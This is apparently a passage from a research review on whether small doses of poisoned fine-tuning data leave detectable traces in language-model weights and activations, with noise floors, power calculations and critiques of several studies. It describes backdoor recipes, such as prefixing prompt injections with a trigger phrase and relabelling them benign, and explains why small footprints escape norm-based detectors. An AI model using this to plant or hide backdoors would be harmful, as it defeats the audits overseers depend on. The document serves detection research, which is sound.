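Two unrelated vectors of equal length are $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, times that length apart. Chang and colleagues found that models pretrained with different seeds ended a relative distance of 1.42 apart, so their weights were essentially unrelated. A rerun with the same seed ended 1.34 from the original, or 94% as far, so sharing a seed does little to bring the weights together in pretraining. All of these runs had nearly the same loss on unseen text.

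Fine-tuned models have a common starting point, so the useful comparison is between their parameter deltas. If two deltas have the same norm $N$ and a cosine of $c$, the distance between the models is

$$N\sqrt{2(1-c)} .$$

If the weight deltas from two runs both have norm $N$, the distance between them is larger than $N$ whenever their cosine $c$ is below 0.5. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on worked mathematics solutions. When they changed only the seed, the cosine between the deltas was 0.07 at their lowest learning rate and 0.36 at their highest. If the norms were similar, the distance between seeds was between 1.1 and 1.4 times $N$.

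The cause is LoRA's random matrix. Since $B$ starts at zero, the first training step can change only $B$. If $G$ is the gradient that the full weight matrix would receive and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a step of plain gradient descent changes the product by

$$\Delta W \propto -\eta\,G A^{\top}A .$$

The gradient determines which outputs of the layer change, but the random matrix $A$ restricts which inputs the change can depend on. At rank 32, $A$ covers only 32 of the layer's thousands of input directions, and a new seed gives a different 32. In the trained weights, Nikolich and colleagues found that the main output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 across seeds, while the main input direction had a cosine similarity of 0.07. Blending the two deltas half and half raised the loss by only 0.004, so the models were otherwise equivalent.

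In the same experiments, one run trained on all the solutions and another, with the same seed, trained only on the correct ones. Their deltas had a cosine of 0.977 and norms of about 2.8, so they were roughly 0.6 apart. Two runs with different seeds and identical data would be between 3.2 and 3.9 apart at that norm, if their cosine lay within the range above. Changing the seed would therefore move the weights five or six times as far as removing every incorrect solution from the data. The seed also had a larger effect than the dose of anomalous examples in a seven-billion-parameter model covered in the next section.

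Outputs vary less. Chang and colleagues gave copies of the same pretrained model the same safety training with the examples in different orders, and measured how often each copy failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. After a correction for sampling noise, these rates had a correlation of 0.984 between copies, compared with 0.811 when the copies came from different pretraining runs on the same data. The average rate was less stable than the pattern across prompts. The order of the safety training examples accounted for 19% of the variance in that average across 150 models.

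Even two measurements of the same model differ somewhat because of noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much a token's computed probability fluctuates on four types of processor, and how this depends on the batch size. An investigator measuring a very small KL divergence should therefore run both models on the same hardware with the same batches, and compare one model with itself to find the noise floor.

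Noise floors for activation differences are harder to find. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) observes that studies of seeds usually report the variance of scores such as accuracy. These scores are a poor substitute for internal measurements, which are also poor substitutes for one another. In fine-tuned language models, Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between how far apart two models' weights are and how much the loss rises when the weights are blended.

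### Why a total norm misses a small footprint

As an earlier example showed, a small footprint at right angles to the ordinary movement barely changes the norm of the parameter delta. For an ordinary movement of $N$ and a footprint of $s$, the norm is

$$\sqrt{N^2+s^2}\;\approx\;N+\frac{s^2}{2N} .$$

For $N=42$, a footprint of 5 raises the norm by 0.7%, to 42.30, and a footprint of 1 raises it by 0.03%, to 42.01. If the norm also varied by 1% between seeds, the increase from a footprint of 5 would be smaller than the typical variation, and the increase from a footprint of 1 would be undetectable.

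Subtracting one run's weights from the other's avoids this problem only if the runs share most of their randomness. With different LoRA seeds, the runs would differ by roughly 50 on the same scale by chance. A footprint of 5 at right angles to that difference would raise the distance to 50.25, which is no better than without the subtraction.

Projection is much more sensitive. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 along which the anomalous examples are expected to move the weights, an investigator can compute

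$$p=\langle \Delta W_{\text{anomalous}}-\Delta W_{\text{control}},\,v\rangle ,$$

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A footprint of 5 along $v$ adds 5 to $p$, and a footprint of 1 adds 1. Most of the chance variation drops out because it points elsewhere. A random movement of length 50, spread evenly over ten million weights, has a typical component of only 0.016 along any one direction. Real variation isn't spread evenly, since it is concentrated in the directions that training uses, so the true noise will be larger than this.

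One way to estimate the direction $v$ is to compute the gradient of the anomalous examples' loss on a control model, which gives the direction in which a plain gradient step would move the weights. Another is to train at a high dose, subtract the matching control run, and use the difference as $v$ when testing lower doses. A direction estimated this way contains noise and recovers only part of each footprint. The dose curve keeps its shape if the estimate recovers the same fraction at every dose, but not if the direction changes with the dose.

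Both options require the investigator to know what the anomalous examples are, or at least to have similar ones, so someone who suspects a problem but doesn't know what it is can't use them.

The direction $v$ must come from different runs than the ones it is used to test, because projecting a difference onto its own direction gives back its full norm. If $v$ came from the same pair, two control runs 50 apart would appear to have a footprint of 50. The investigator should also project the differences between pairs of control runs onto $v$ to see how large a footprint chance produces. Choosing the layer with the largest gap and then reporting that gap is a milder version of the same error.

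With LoRA, a direction found with one seed would recover only 7% to 36% of a footprint from another if footprints rotate between seeds as much as the whole delta did for Nikolich and colleagues. Using the same initial $A$ in every run should remove most of this loss. If the runs already exist, researchers can instead compare only the output directions, which agreed closely between seeds.

### Matched controls in SilentCall

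*SilentCall* compares each anomalous run with a control trained by the same recipe. The control was trained on 3,181 ordinary conversations, and the anomalous run on the same conversations plus an altered copy of each. Altered conversations therefore made up half the anomalous run's dataset, a far larger share than in the courier case, so their effect on the model should have been much easier to find.

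The paper measures weight changes with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares the distribution of the trained weights in a tensor with that of the starting weights. A value of 0.03 means that for some cut-off, the share of weights below it differs by 3 percentage points. For each model, the paper reports the largest value across the tensors measured. For activations, it fits a bell curve to each dimension of the hidden states on 500 conversations without the trigger, then adds up the KL divergences from the starting model. This sum differs from the KL divergence between output probabilities.

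| Measurement | 4-billion model: control | 4-billion model: anomalous | Ratio | 8-billion model: control | 8-billion model: anomalous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest KS, two passes | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| Largest KS, equal steps | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 1.95 | 0.0280 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |
| Activation KL, two passes | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

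The second row corrects for the difference in training length by comparing the anomalous run at step 199 of 398 with the control at its final step, 200. The 8-billion-parameter model's ratio then falls below the paper's cut-off of 1.3. The paper argues that training length can't explain the remaining difference, because the control's KS value grew by a factor of only about 1.05 per 100 extra steps.

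The learning rate schedule weakens that argument. Both runs used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly and then declines to near zero by the last step. At step 199 the anomalous run was only halfway through its schedule, so its learning rate had been higher for longer. Summed up to that step, its learning rate was about 1.6 times the control's. The factor of 1.05 doesn't correct for this, because it comes from the second half of the control run, when the learning rate was already falling. A better control would have trained on ordinary conversations for 398 steps with the same schedule.

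The larger problem is that each model size had only one run of each kind, with different seeds. The KS value was higher in the anomalous run for every tensor measured, but tensors from the same run share its random variation, so they don't count as repeated experiments. The paper acknowledges that its thresholds come from a single control seed and aren't a calibrated noise floor. For the 8-billion model, it relies instead on the activation KL, where the ratio of 1.20 exceeds a cut-off of 1.15. But that ratio comes from the full-length runs, and the paper doesn't report one for runs with equal numbers of steps.

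The KS statistic is also poorly suited to small doses. It doesn't depend on which weights moved, so it would be zero if two weights simply swapped values. If the weights follow a bell curve and training moves them independently of their starting values, the statistic is about $0.12\,\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the typical movement divided by the spread of the weights. Halving the movement would therefore cut the statistic to a quarter.

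### Paired seeds and the number of runs

Repeating both arms of the experiment (the anomalous runs and the controls) with several seeds provides the missing noise floor. Suppose the measurement has standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds in each arm, and the anomalous examples shift its average by $d\sigma$. With $n$ runs per arm, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5% level detects a difference when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving $d\sigma=2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ gives

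$$n=\frac{2\times2.8^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{16}{d^2} .$$

Detecting a shift of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 runs per arm, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. In the earlier example, the norm was 42 and varied by 1% between seeds. A footprint of 5 would shift that norm by 0.7 standard deviations, which requires about 32 runs per arm to detect. A footprint of 1 would require about 20,000. If the projection onto a known direction had a standard deviation of 1 between seeds, detecting a footprint of 1 would require about 16 runs per arm.

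Pairing runs can reduce these numbers. The investigator trains an anomalous run and a control with the same seed, so that they share their initial weights and the order of their common examples, and then analyses the difference within each pair. If the two measurements have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the investigator needs about $16(1-\rho)/d^2$ pairs. With $\rho=0.9$ and $d=0.5$, the formula gives 6 pairs. It underestimates the number needed when samples are very small, and the true number is nearer 9, which is still far fewer than 63 runs per arm.

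However, pairing runs by seed narrows the confidence interval only if their results are positively correlated. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 15 shared seeds and found a correlation of −0.36, so pairing widened the interval. With 15 pairs, a correlation of that size is consistent with chance. The two methods also train different sets of weights, so a shared seed gives them less in common than it would give two LoRA runs that differ by 20 examples.

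The calculation also assumes that both arms vary equally, which may not be true near the learned dose. *SilentCall* trained four seeds on the same mixture of 2,000 anomalous and 2,386 ordinary conversations. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the learned behaviour appeared in 23% of triggered tests for one seed and 99.7% for another. If the internal footprint varies similarly, a noise floor measured only on controls will be too low for these doses.

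Dozens of runs are too expensive for most studies. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds and notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. With three unpaired runs per arm, a standard t-test would detect a shift of one standard deviation only about one time in six. To reach 80% power, the shift must be about 3.1 standard deviations, which is more than the formula suggests because three runs also give a poor estimate of the noise.

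A null result from three seeds can therefore rule out a large footprint but not a small one. If the test uses a norm of 42 that varies by 1%, it would usually detect a footprint only once it reached about 10.5, a quarter of the ordinary movement. If the test uses a projection with a standard deviation of 1, the same six runs would usually be enough to detect a footprint of about 3.

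## How does the change in the weights grow with the number of examples?

Lelle's preprint comes closest to answering this question directly. It varies the number of anomalous examples from 0 to 50 while keeping the clean data and the number of training steps fixed. Its main model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, learns to classify prompts as benign or as injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. To make each anomalous example, Lelle copies an injection, puts a fixed phrase citing a technical standard in front, and changes the label to benign. The original stays in the clean data with the correct label. If the model learns the pattern, the phrase becomes a trigger, and the model labels injections that start with it as benign.

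At these settings the model processes each example about six times, so three anomalous examples amount to about 17 exposures, and 50 examples amount to about 270.

### Behaviour at each dose

Lelle tested the behaviour on 60 injections that were not in the training data, counting how many the model labelled benign when the trigger came first. At doses of 3, 5 and 10, the model labelled at most one benign, no more than the clean model did. At doses of 25 and 50, it labelled all 60 benign. These results come from one run per dose.

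A second sweep used three seeds at every dose from 15 to 24 examples. The average success rate was 31% at 15 examples, 73% at 20 and 94% at 24. It fell from 79% at 21 to 69% at 22, where results also varied most between seeds (standard deviation 22 percentage points). Since Lelle tested nothing between 10 and 15, the learned dose for this test is from 11 to 15. A count of zero in 60 prompts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the behaviour may not have been entirely absent at the low doses.

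### The spread of the norms

LoRA adapts seven weight matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, or 196 in total. For each matrix, Lelle computes the normalised Frobenius norm of the change, which is the root-mean-square change per entry. The preprint's main statistic is the standard deviation of those 196 norms, which measures how unevenly the changes are spread across the network. It stays the same if every norm rises by the same amount, and goes up when the matrices that already changed most change even more.

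The anomalous examples had that effect. Four of the seven matrices in a layer belong to attention and three (called gate, up and down) to the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. The gate matrices change most in clean training, with an average norm of $2.85\times10^{-4}$, and their average norm was 2.9% higher in the anomalous runs. The value matrices, which belong to attention, have an average norm of $1.71\times10^{-4}$ in clean training, and theirs was only 0.4% higher. Averaged over the seven types, the norm rises by 1.7%, but the standard deviation of the seven averages rises by 5.7%, so the statistic magnifies a modest change in the norms.

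As in the earlier examples, the footprint could be much larger than the change in the norm. If the footprint were at right angles to the ordinary movement, it would have to be 24% as large as that movement to raise the norm by 2.9%.

To test whether the spread identifies anomalous runs, Lelle compared the 30 runs at doses 15 to 24 with four clean runs. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous run has a larger spread than a randomly chosen clean one, was 1.000, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The spread ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$) in the clean runs and from 1.062 to 1.119 in the anomalous ones.

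This was the best of 19 statistics tried on the same runs, but choosing among 19 can't explain the result. If the examples had no effect and the runs were independent, any one statistic would rank the four clean runs lowest about once in 46,000 tries. The gap between the groups is small, however. The preprint describes it as roughly ten times the clean runs' spread, but its figures give a gap of 0.010 and a clean range of 0.028, a ratio of about a third. Four clean runs are also too few to show how high a clean run can score.

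### Three, five and ten examples

Perfect separation between 0 and 15 or more examples shows that the weights differ, but not how the change grows with the number of examples. The AUC calculation leaves out 3, 5 and 10 examples, the doses that matter most for estimating that growth. Lelle measured the weights at those doses, with a single run at each.

| Dose | Triggered injections labelled benign | Spread of the norms ($\times10^{-4}$) | Change from the clean mean | Runs behind the spread |
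|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.043 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 | +1.6% | 1 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 | +5.6% | 1 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.113 | +6.7% | 1 |
| 15 | 31% | 1.079 | +3.5% | 4 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.085 | +4.0% | 4 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 | +6.5% | 1 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 | +8.6% | 1 |

All three low-dose runs score above the highest clean run, although their behaviour looks the same. The result at 3 examples is weak evidence, because a fifth clean run would also beat the other four one time in five. The results at 5 and 10 are stronger evidence because they lie more than five clean standard deviations above the clean mean, although four runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation. The low-dose runs also share a seed, so if that seed produces a large spread, all three results are too high. The right comparison is a clean run with the same seed, but the preprint's table gives only the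 mean and range of the clean runs. Depending on where the same-seed run falls in that range, the shift at 3 examples could be anything from 0.008 to 0.036.

Even if the shift is real, it isn't clear what the model learned. It may have memorised the five altered prompts without learning a rule that carries over to new ones, which the behavioural test wouldn't detect because it uses only new prompts. Training on the same prompts with the phrase in front but the correct label would help show what caused the shift. If the spread still rose, the phrase alone would be enough to cause it; otherwise, the contradictory labels would be the likely cause.

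The spread also doesn't rise steadily with the number of examples. All eight runs at 15 and 20 examples have a smaller spread than the single runs at 5 and 10. Chance could explain this, since other runs between 16 and 24 examples scored from 1.062 to 1.119. But if chance can move a run that far, the results at 5 and 10 could be much too high, and they don't give a reliable slope. From 3 examples to 50, the excess over the clean mean grows as the number of examples to the power of 0.6, close to a square root. Leaving out the single run at 3 examples lowers the exponent to 0.2, which is nearly flat.

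There is some indirect evidence of a slope between 15 and 24 examples. Lelle gives each run a behavioural score, based on how much more effective the best of 20 test phrases is than the average one. Across the 34 runs, this score and the spread of the norms had a rank correlation of 0.74. The four clean runs are lowest on both measures, which would produce a correlation of about 0.31 even if the other 30 were in random order. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 among the 30 anomalous runs, so those that learned the trigger better also tended to have a larger spread. However, this doesn't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the particular examples drawn, since both influence how well a run learns.

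### The same sweep on a larger model

Lelle repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, this time with three seeds at each of the low doses. The larger model needed fewer examples to learn the behaviour. The spread of the norms barely responded:

| Dose | Triggered injections labelled benign | Spread of the norms ($\times10^{-5}$) | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
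| 0 | 0% | 6.13 | 5.78–6.32 |
| 3 | 6% | 6.06 | 5.77–6.27 |
| 5 | 26% | 6.13 | 5.73–6.38 |
| 7 | 66% | 6.13 | 5.76–6.36 |
| 10 | 85% | 6.24 | 6.00–6.38 |
| 15 | 96% | 6.13 | 5.80–6.36 |

The doses from 3 to 15 examples all use the same three seeds, so differences between seeds affect every average equally. From 3 to 15 examples, the behaviour went from almost absent to almost certain, but the statistic rose by only 1%. Its average at 15 examples is the same as for clean runs.

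Across all 23 runs, including single runs at 20, 25, 35 and 50 examples, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no other statistic reached 0.70. The cause is the seed, since runs with seed 1 stayed between 5.73 and 6.00 at every dose while runs with seed 42 stayed between 6.23 and 6.42. A clean run with seed 42 therefore scores higher than any anomalous run with seed 1. The anomalous examples shifted the score by an average of 4.2 clean standard deviations on the small model and about a quarter of one on the large model. Detecting a shift that small would take roughly 250 unpaired runs per arm, by the formula in the previous section.

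Lelle used seed 42 for every run with more than 15 examples, so the higher scores of those runs, from 6.31 to 6.42, partly reflect the seed. The clean run with that seed must lie between 6.23, the lowest score for the seed, and 6.32, the highest clean score. Fifty examples therefore raised the spread by between 1.6% and 3%, not by the 4.7% found by comparing with the clean average. The same problem affects the preprint's figures for individual matrices. The norm of the up matrices was 1.6% above the clean average in runs with 15 or more examples, 3.6% above it in runs with 25 or more, and 4.3% above it at 50. The last two figures compare seed 42 alone with a clean average over four seeds, so the apparent slope may partly reflect the seed.

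Lelle suggests measuring each run against the average of several clean runs. This can't improve the AUC when each run has a single score, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order. Subtracting the score of the clean run with the same seed should help, because the spread varied by at most 0.27 across all doses within a seed, but by as much as 0.64 between seeds at a single dose.

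A behaviour can appear without much change in the norms if it depends on small changes in the right places. An experiment on the 1.5B model supports this. Lelle took a model trained on 25 anomalous examples and, while running it on triggered prompts, replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean model. The success rate was 73% without any replacement, and it fell to as low as 3% for the down matrices, 10% for the gate matrices and 47% for the value matrices. The norm of the down matrices had grown by 1.9%, compared with 2.9% for the gate matrices. The experiment compares only one pair of models, but in that pair the behaviour did not depend most on the matrices that grew most.

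### Another model family, and the effect of LoRA rank

On Llama 3.2 1B, a model from a different family, Lelle compared three clean runs with three runs at 25 examples. The spread of the norms no longer separated the two groups (AUC 0.56), so the 1.5B result depends on the model. The norms rose more evenly on Llama, and their average separated the groups perfectly, though the lowest anomalous run was only 1.1% above the highest clean one. With three runs on each side, a given statistic will place all the anomalous runs above all the clean ones by chance one time in 20, and the preprint again compares many statistics. The experiment also can't show a slope, because it has only one dose besides zero.

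Lelle also varied the rank of the LoRA matrices on the 1.5B model at a fixed dose of 25:

| Rank | Triggered injections labelled benign | Clean spread ($\times10^{-5}$) | Anomalous spread ($\times10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 100% (one run) | 10.24–10.52 | 11.11 (one run) |
| 32 | 100% | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

The statistic separated clean from anomalous runs at every rank, but a cut-off set at one rank doesn't work at another. The rank-16 cut-off would miss every anomalous run at rank 8 and flag every clean run at rank 32. The size of the shift also didn't track how often the trigger worked. The trigger worked about half the time at rank 8 and every time at rank 16, but the spread rose by about 6% in both cases.

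The weights may change less at higher rank, although the table seems to show the opposite. LoRA normally multiplies the product $BA$ by a constant, alpha, divided by the rank, but the preprint's formula for the norm leaves this multiplier out. Lelle keeps alpha at 16, so the multiplier is 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. Including it would make the clean spread about 15.9 at rank 8, 10.4 at rank 16 and 6.3 at rank 32. The percentage differences between clean and anomalous runs stay the same, because the multiplier affects both equally.

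All of these comparisons use clean runs trained on the same task as the anomalous ones. Without that match, the norm is much less informative. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. It compared 400 benign adapters (sets of trained LoRA matrices) per model, trained on eight datasets including mathematics problems, code and film reviews, with 100 adapters whose training data contained 1%, 3% or 5% anomalous examples. The norm alone gave an average AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61. Measures of how far the largest singular value dominates the others, which show whether a matrix changed mainly in one direction, gave 0.75 to 0.83.

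Lelle found the reverse. Norms separated the runs almost perfectly, and measures of concentration performed close to chance. The choice of benign runs could explain much of this, because adapters trained on code and on film reviews probably differ in norm by far more than the few percent that anomalous examples add. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 such features into a detector that made no errors on 100 further adapters per model. But they report the three fractions of anomalous data together, so their result shows a difference between some anomalous data and none, not whether 5% has a larger effect on the weights than 1%.

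### Larger doses on GPT-2

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, tested much larger doses, from 100 to 8,000 examples. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to correct users' false statements, and another to agree with them. The agreeable copy wrote thousands of random number sequences. They then trained new copies of the correcting model on different quantities of these sequences, to see whether the tendency to agree would pass through data that contains no mention of it. They trained the controls on number sequences from the original GPT-2.

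After training on 250 sequences, the model agreed with false statements about 94% of the time, and with more sequences the rate stayed within about 10 points of that level. The next smaller number tested was 100, so the jump happened somewhere between 100 and 250 sequences.

For the weights, Vir and Bhatnagar report that both the anomalous model and its control ended at a distance of about 40 to 45 from their common starting point, and about 35 from each other. They conclude that the two moved in very similar directions and that the anomalous data caused only a small deviation. The numbers don't support this. If both distances from the start are 42.5, the cosine between the two parameter deltas is

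$$1-\frac{35^2}{2\times42.5^2}\approx0.66,$$

which is an angle of 49 degrees. The anomalous model moved about 28 units in the control's direction and 32 at right angles to it. Over the full range of distances they give, the cosine is between 0.62 and 0.70. That is far from the zero expected of unrelated directions, but the deviation is larger than the shared part.

The distance of 35 includes chance variation, so it isn't a footprint either. To interpret it, we need two controls trained with different seeds on the original GPT-2's sequences. If the controls also ended 35 apart, there would be no sign of a footprint. If they ended 10 apart, nearly all of the 35 would come from the source of the data.

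The paper's other geometric evidence has the same gap. Vir and Bhatnagar plot the starting model, the control and the anomalous model at 8,000 examples along their two main directions of variation. The two trained models move in opposite directions along the second axis, and Vir and Bhatnagar take this as a sign that the anomalous data steers the weights towards agreement. But whenever two models are equally far from the start and less than 60 degrees apart, as these are, the first axis points from the start to the midpoint between them, and the second runs from one to the other. Two controls with different seeds would also move in opposite directions along the second axis.

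The experiment can't show how the change in the weights scales with the number of anomalous examples, because the number sequences make up the entire training set. Going from 100 to 8,000 sequences therefore takes 80 times as many training steps if the number of passes is fixed. If the number of steps is fixed instead, training repeats each sequence 80 times as often with 100 sequences as with 8,000.

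The total change in the weights can shrink as examples are added, because each example is repeated fewer times. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on sets of one to six images, with all other settings fixed. The norm of the weight change was smaller for larger sets. They attribute this to overfitting, which sets in faster on a smaller set. A simple classifier using only the norm of each layer's change identified the exact number of images 65% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

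The norm falls as the whole dataset grows, so a larger norm suggests fewer examples. This effect should matter little in Lelle's sweep, where 50 anomalous examples enlarge the dataset by only 9%, but it could easily dominate a sweep in which the anomalous examples are the only data.

### Earlier comparisons

Some older studies also compared the weights of models trained with and without anomalous data, mostly at fractions far above those in the courier case. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a model of program code, once on clean data and once on data in which renamed variables served as triggers. The triggers worked 99% of the time, but the distributions of attention weights in the two models were almost indistinguishable. After subtracting the pretrained weights, the team saw that slightly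 fewer weights in the anomalous model had stayed close to their starting values. With only one model of each kind, we can't tell how this difference grows with the number of anomalous examples, or whether it is larger than the normal variation between training runs.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on medical questions, with harmful answers making up 0%, 50% or 100% of the data. The largest entries in the LoRA matrices grew with the fraction of harmful answers. These three points suggest a rising curve, but they can't show how it behaves near zero because the smallest nonzero fraction was 50%. The 100% dataset also contained no clean examples.

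*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) covers the widest range of anomalous fractions, from 2% to 50%, across 174 image classifiers with triggers. It also includes 502 classifiers without triggers. The method uses only the last layer, where each class has its own row of weights. Images with the trigger come from every class but all carry the same label, so training repeatedly increases the weights in that label's row. The score is the gap between the highest and second-highest row averages, divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest.

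The score tended to rise with the anomalous fraction, with a correlation of 0.27 when the trigger was a small coloured shape and 0.51 when it was a photo filter. In a straight-line fit, the fraction explains only 7% of the variation in the score for the shapes and 26% for the filters. Much of the rest may be due to differences in the classifiers' architecture, training images and strength of trigger.

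## What happens to activation differences when the examples are fewer or diluted?

Unlike the norm of a weight change, an activation difference can hint at what the model learned, because researchers have ways of turning the vector into words. Minder and colleagues combine several of these in the Activation Difference Lens, introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They apply it to models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject. In two further experiments, they reduce the number of training documents or mix in unrelated text.

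### How the lens works

The method first computes the mean difference described earlier, using middle-layer activations on 10,000 unrelated texts. It averages separately at each of the first five tokens, which gives five vectors.

The next step is to decode each difference vector into tokens. The simpler technique, the logit lens, passes the vector through the model's output layer as if it were a final activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope, which gave better results, uses a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again, with a question mark at the end. The investigator replaces the activation at the question mark with the difference vector, and the model continues the pattern by producing a token that matches the vector. Because the example words affect the answer, Minder and colleagues use three different sets and keep only the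 tokens that rank highly with all three.

The last step is steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activations at every token as it generates text. One model had learned false advice about baking cakes. When the team steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started describing a cake-baking method.

The team scores the decoded tokens by using a language model to judge how many of the top 20 relate to the subject of the fine-tuning data. It scores steering by measuring how close the steered text is in meaning to the fine-tuning data.

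### Results on narrowly trained models

The main tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word. The last had trained only on number sequences written by a model with a preference for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant, depending on the model. For the model trained on number sequences, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

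Minder and colleagues then gave the decoded tokens and steered texts to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to identify what each model had trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the starting and fine-tuned models. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required naming the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

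| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary outputs only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These traces seem to require a narrow training set. Three models compared before and after ordinary chat training showed little or no trace of it. Adapting models to medical, food or satellite images left only faint traces.

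Minder and colleagues propose overfitting as the explanation. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards cakes whatever the text is about, because the training set has no texts on other topics where this shift would raise the loss.

### Why readability doesn't measure size

Before decoding or steering, the method rescales the difference vector to the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations. Differences of length 0.01 and 10 in the same direction therefore become the same vector. For Patchscope, a language model then picks the best of 30 multipliers between 0.5 and 200 to scale this vector. For steering, a search finds the largest multiplier at which at least eight of ten outputs are still coherent.

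The scores therefore depend on how closely the vector points towards the subject, not on its original length. To see how this affects a dose curve, suppose the anomalous examples shift the mean activation by $s$ in a direction related to their content, and the rest of training shifts it by 5 at right angles to that direction. The full difference then has length $\sqrt{s^2+25}$, and its cosine with the content direction is $s/\sqrt{s^2+25}$.

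| Content shift $s$ | Length of the full difference | Cosine with the content direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.6 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.20 |

Halving $s$ from 20 to 10 should leave the vector almost as readable as before. Reducing $s$ from 5 to 1 should make the subject much harder to read, although the vector's full length drops by only about a quarter. If the decoded tokens stop making sense at a cosine of about 0.4, a plot of readability against dose will appear to have a threshold even if $s$ shrinks smoothly.

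Subtracting the mean difference of a matched control run would remove the 5 and leave $s$, plus the chance variation between runs. Using more comparison texts doesn't reduce that variation, because a new training seed can shift the mean. Averaging over 10,000 texts only makes the error from random variation between texts 100 times smaller.

Rescaling also helps to interpret a loss of readability. If a smaller dose only shortened the vector, the rescaled vector and the scores would stay the same. A real drop in the scores therefore means that the vector's direction has changed.

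### Fewer documents

The models with false facts were normally trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Minder and colleagues retrained Qwen3 1.7B on smaller sets for two of the facts, the cake-baking advice and a false report that Kansas voters had removed abortion rights from the state constitution. With fewer documents, the decoded tokens were less relevant and the steered text resembled the training data less.

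Belief in the false facts declined too. The team measures belief by averaging the results of three tests, in which the model chooses between the true and false versions in a multiple-choice question, answers an open question about the subject, and judges which of two described worlds is more likely to be real. The traces and the belief fell together, so this experiment provides no evidence that one persists without the other at low doses.

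The drop in the scores means that the vector's direction became less specific to the subject, possibly because the model learns the general style of the synthetic documents before it learns their subject. If so, style would account for a larger share of the shift in a model trained on fewer documents.

The training sets contained only anomalous documents, so a smaller set may also have meant shorter training, as with the GPT-2 number sequences in the previous section. Training on the smaller sets for the original number of steps would show how much of the decline comes from having fewer distinct documents.

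### Diluting the same documents

In the second experiment, Minder and colleagues keep the 40,000 documents and add up to 80,000 unrelated web pages. They report results for Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

| Web pages added | Anomalous fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Clear traces |
| 4,000 | 91% | Much weaker traces, already at baseline for Llama |
| 40,000 | 50% | Agents' average grade no higher than 2 in any setting |
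| 80,000 | 33% | Steering close to baseline for all three models |

Belief in the false facts also fell in Llama as the traces disappeared, but it fell considerably less in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen kept some relevant tokens at every ratio. Small differences between ratios may not mean much, because the language model that judges the tokens is inconsistent. The scores for the unchanged starting model also varied slightly from one ratio to the next.

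The drop after adding only 4,000 pages is surprising, because the dose stayed the same and the anomalous fraction fell by only nine percentage points. Simple competition between the two kinds of text would predict a much smaller effect. Suppose the model can learn only one constant shift $b$, where the best value is 1 for the $n$ anomalous documents and 0 for the $m$ web pages. Training minimises

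$$\frac{n}{2}(1-b)^2+\frac{m}{2}b^2,$$

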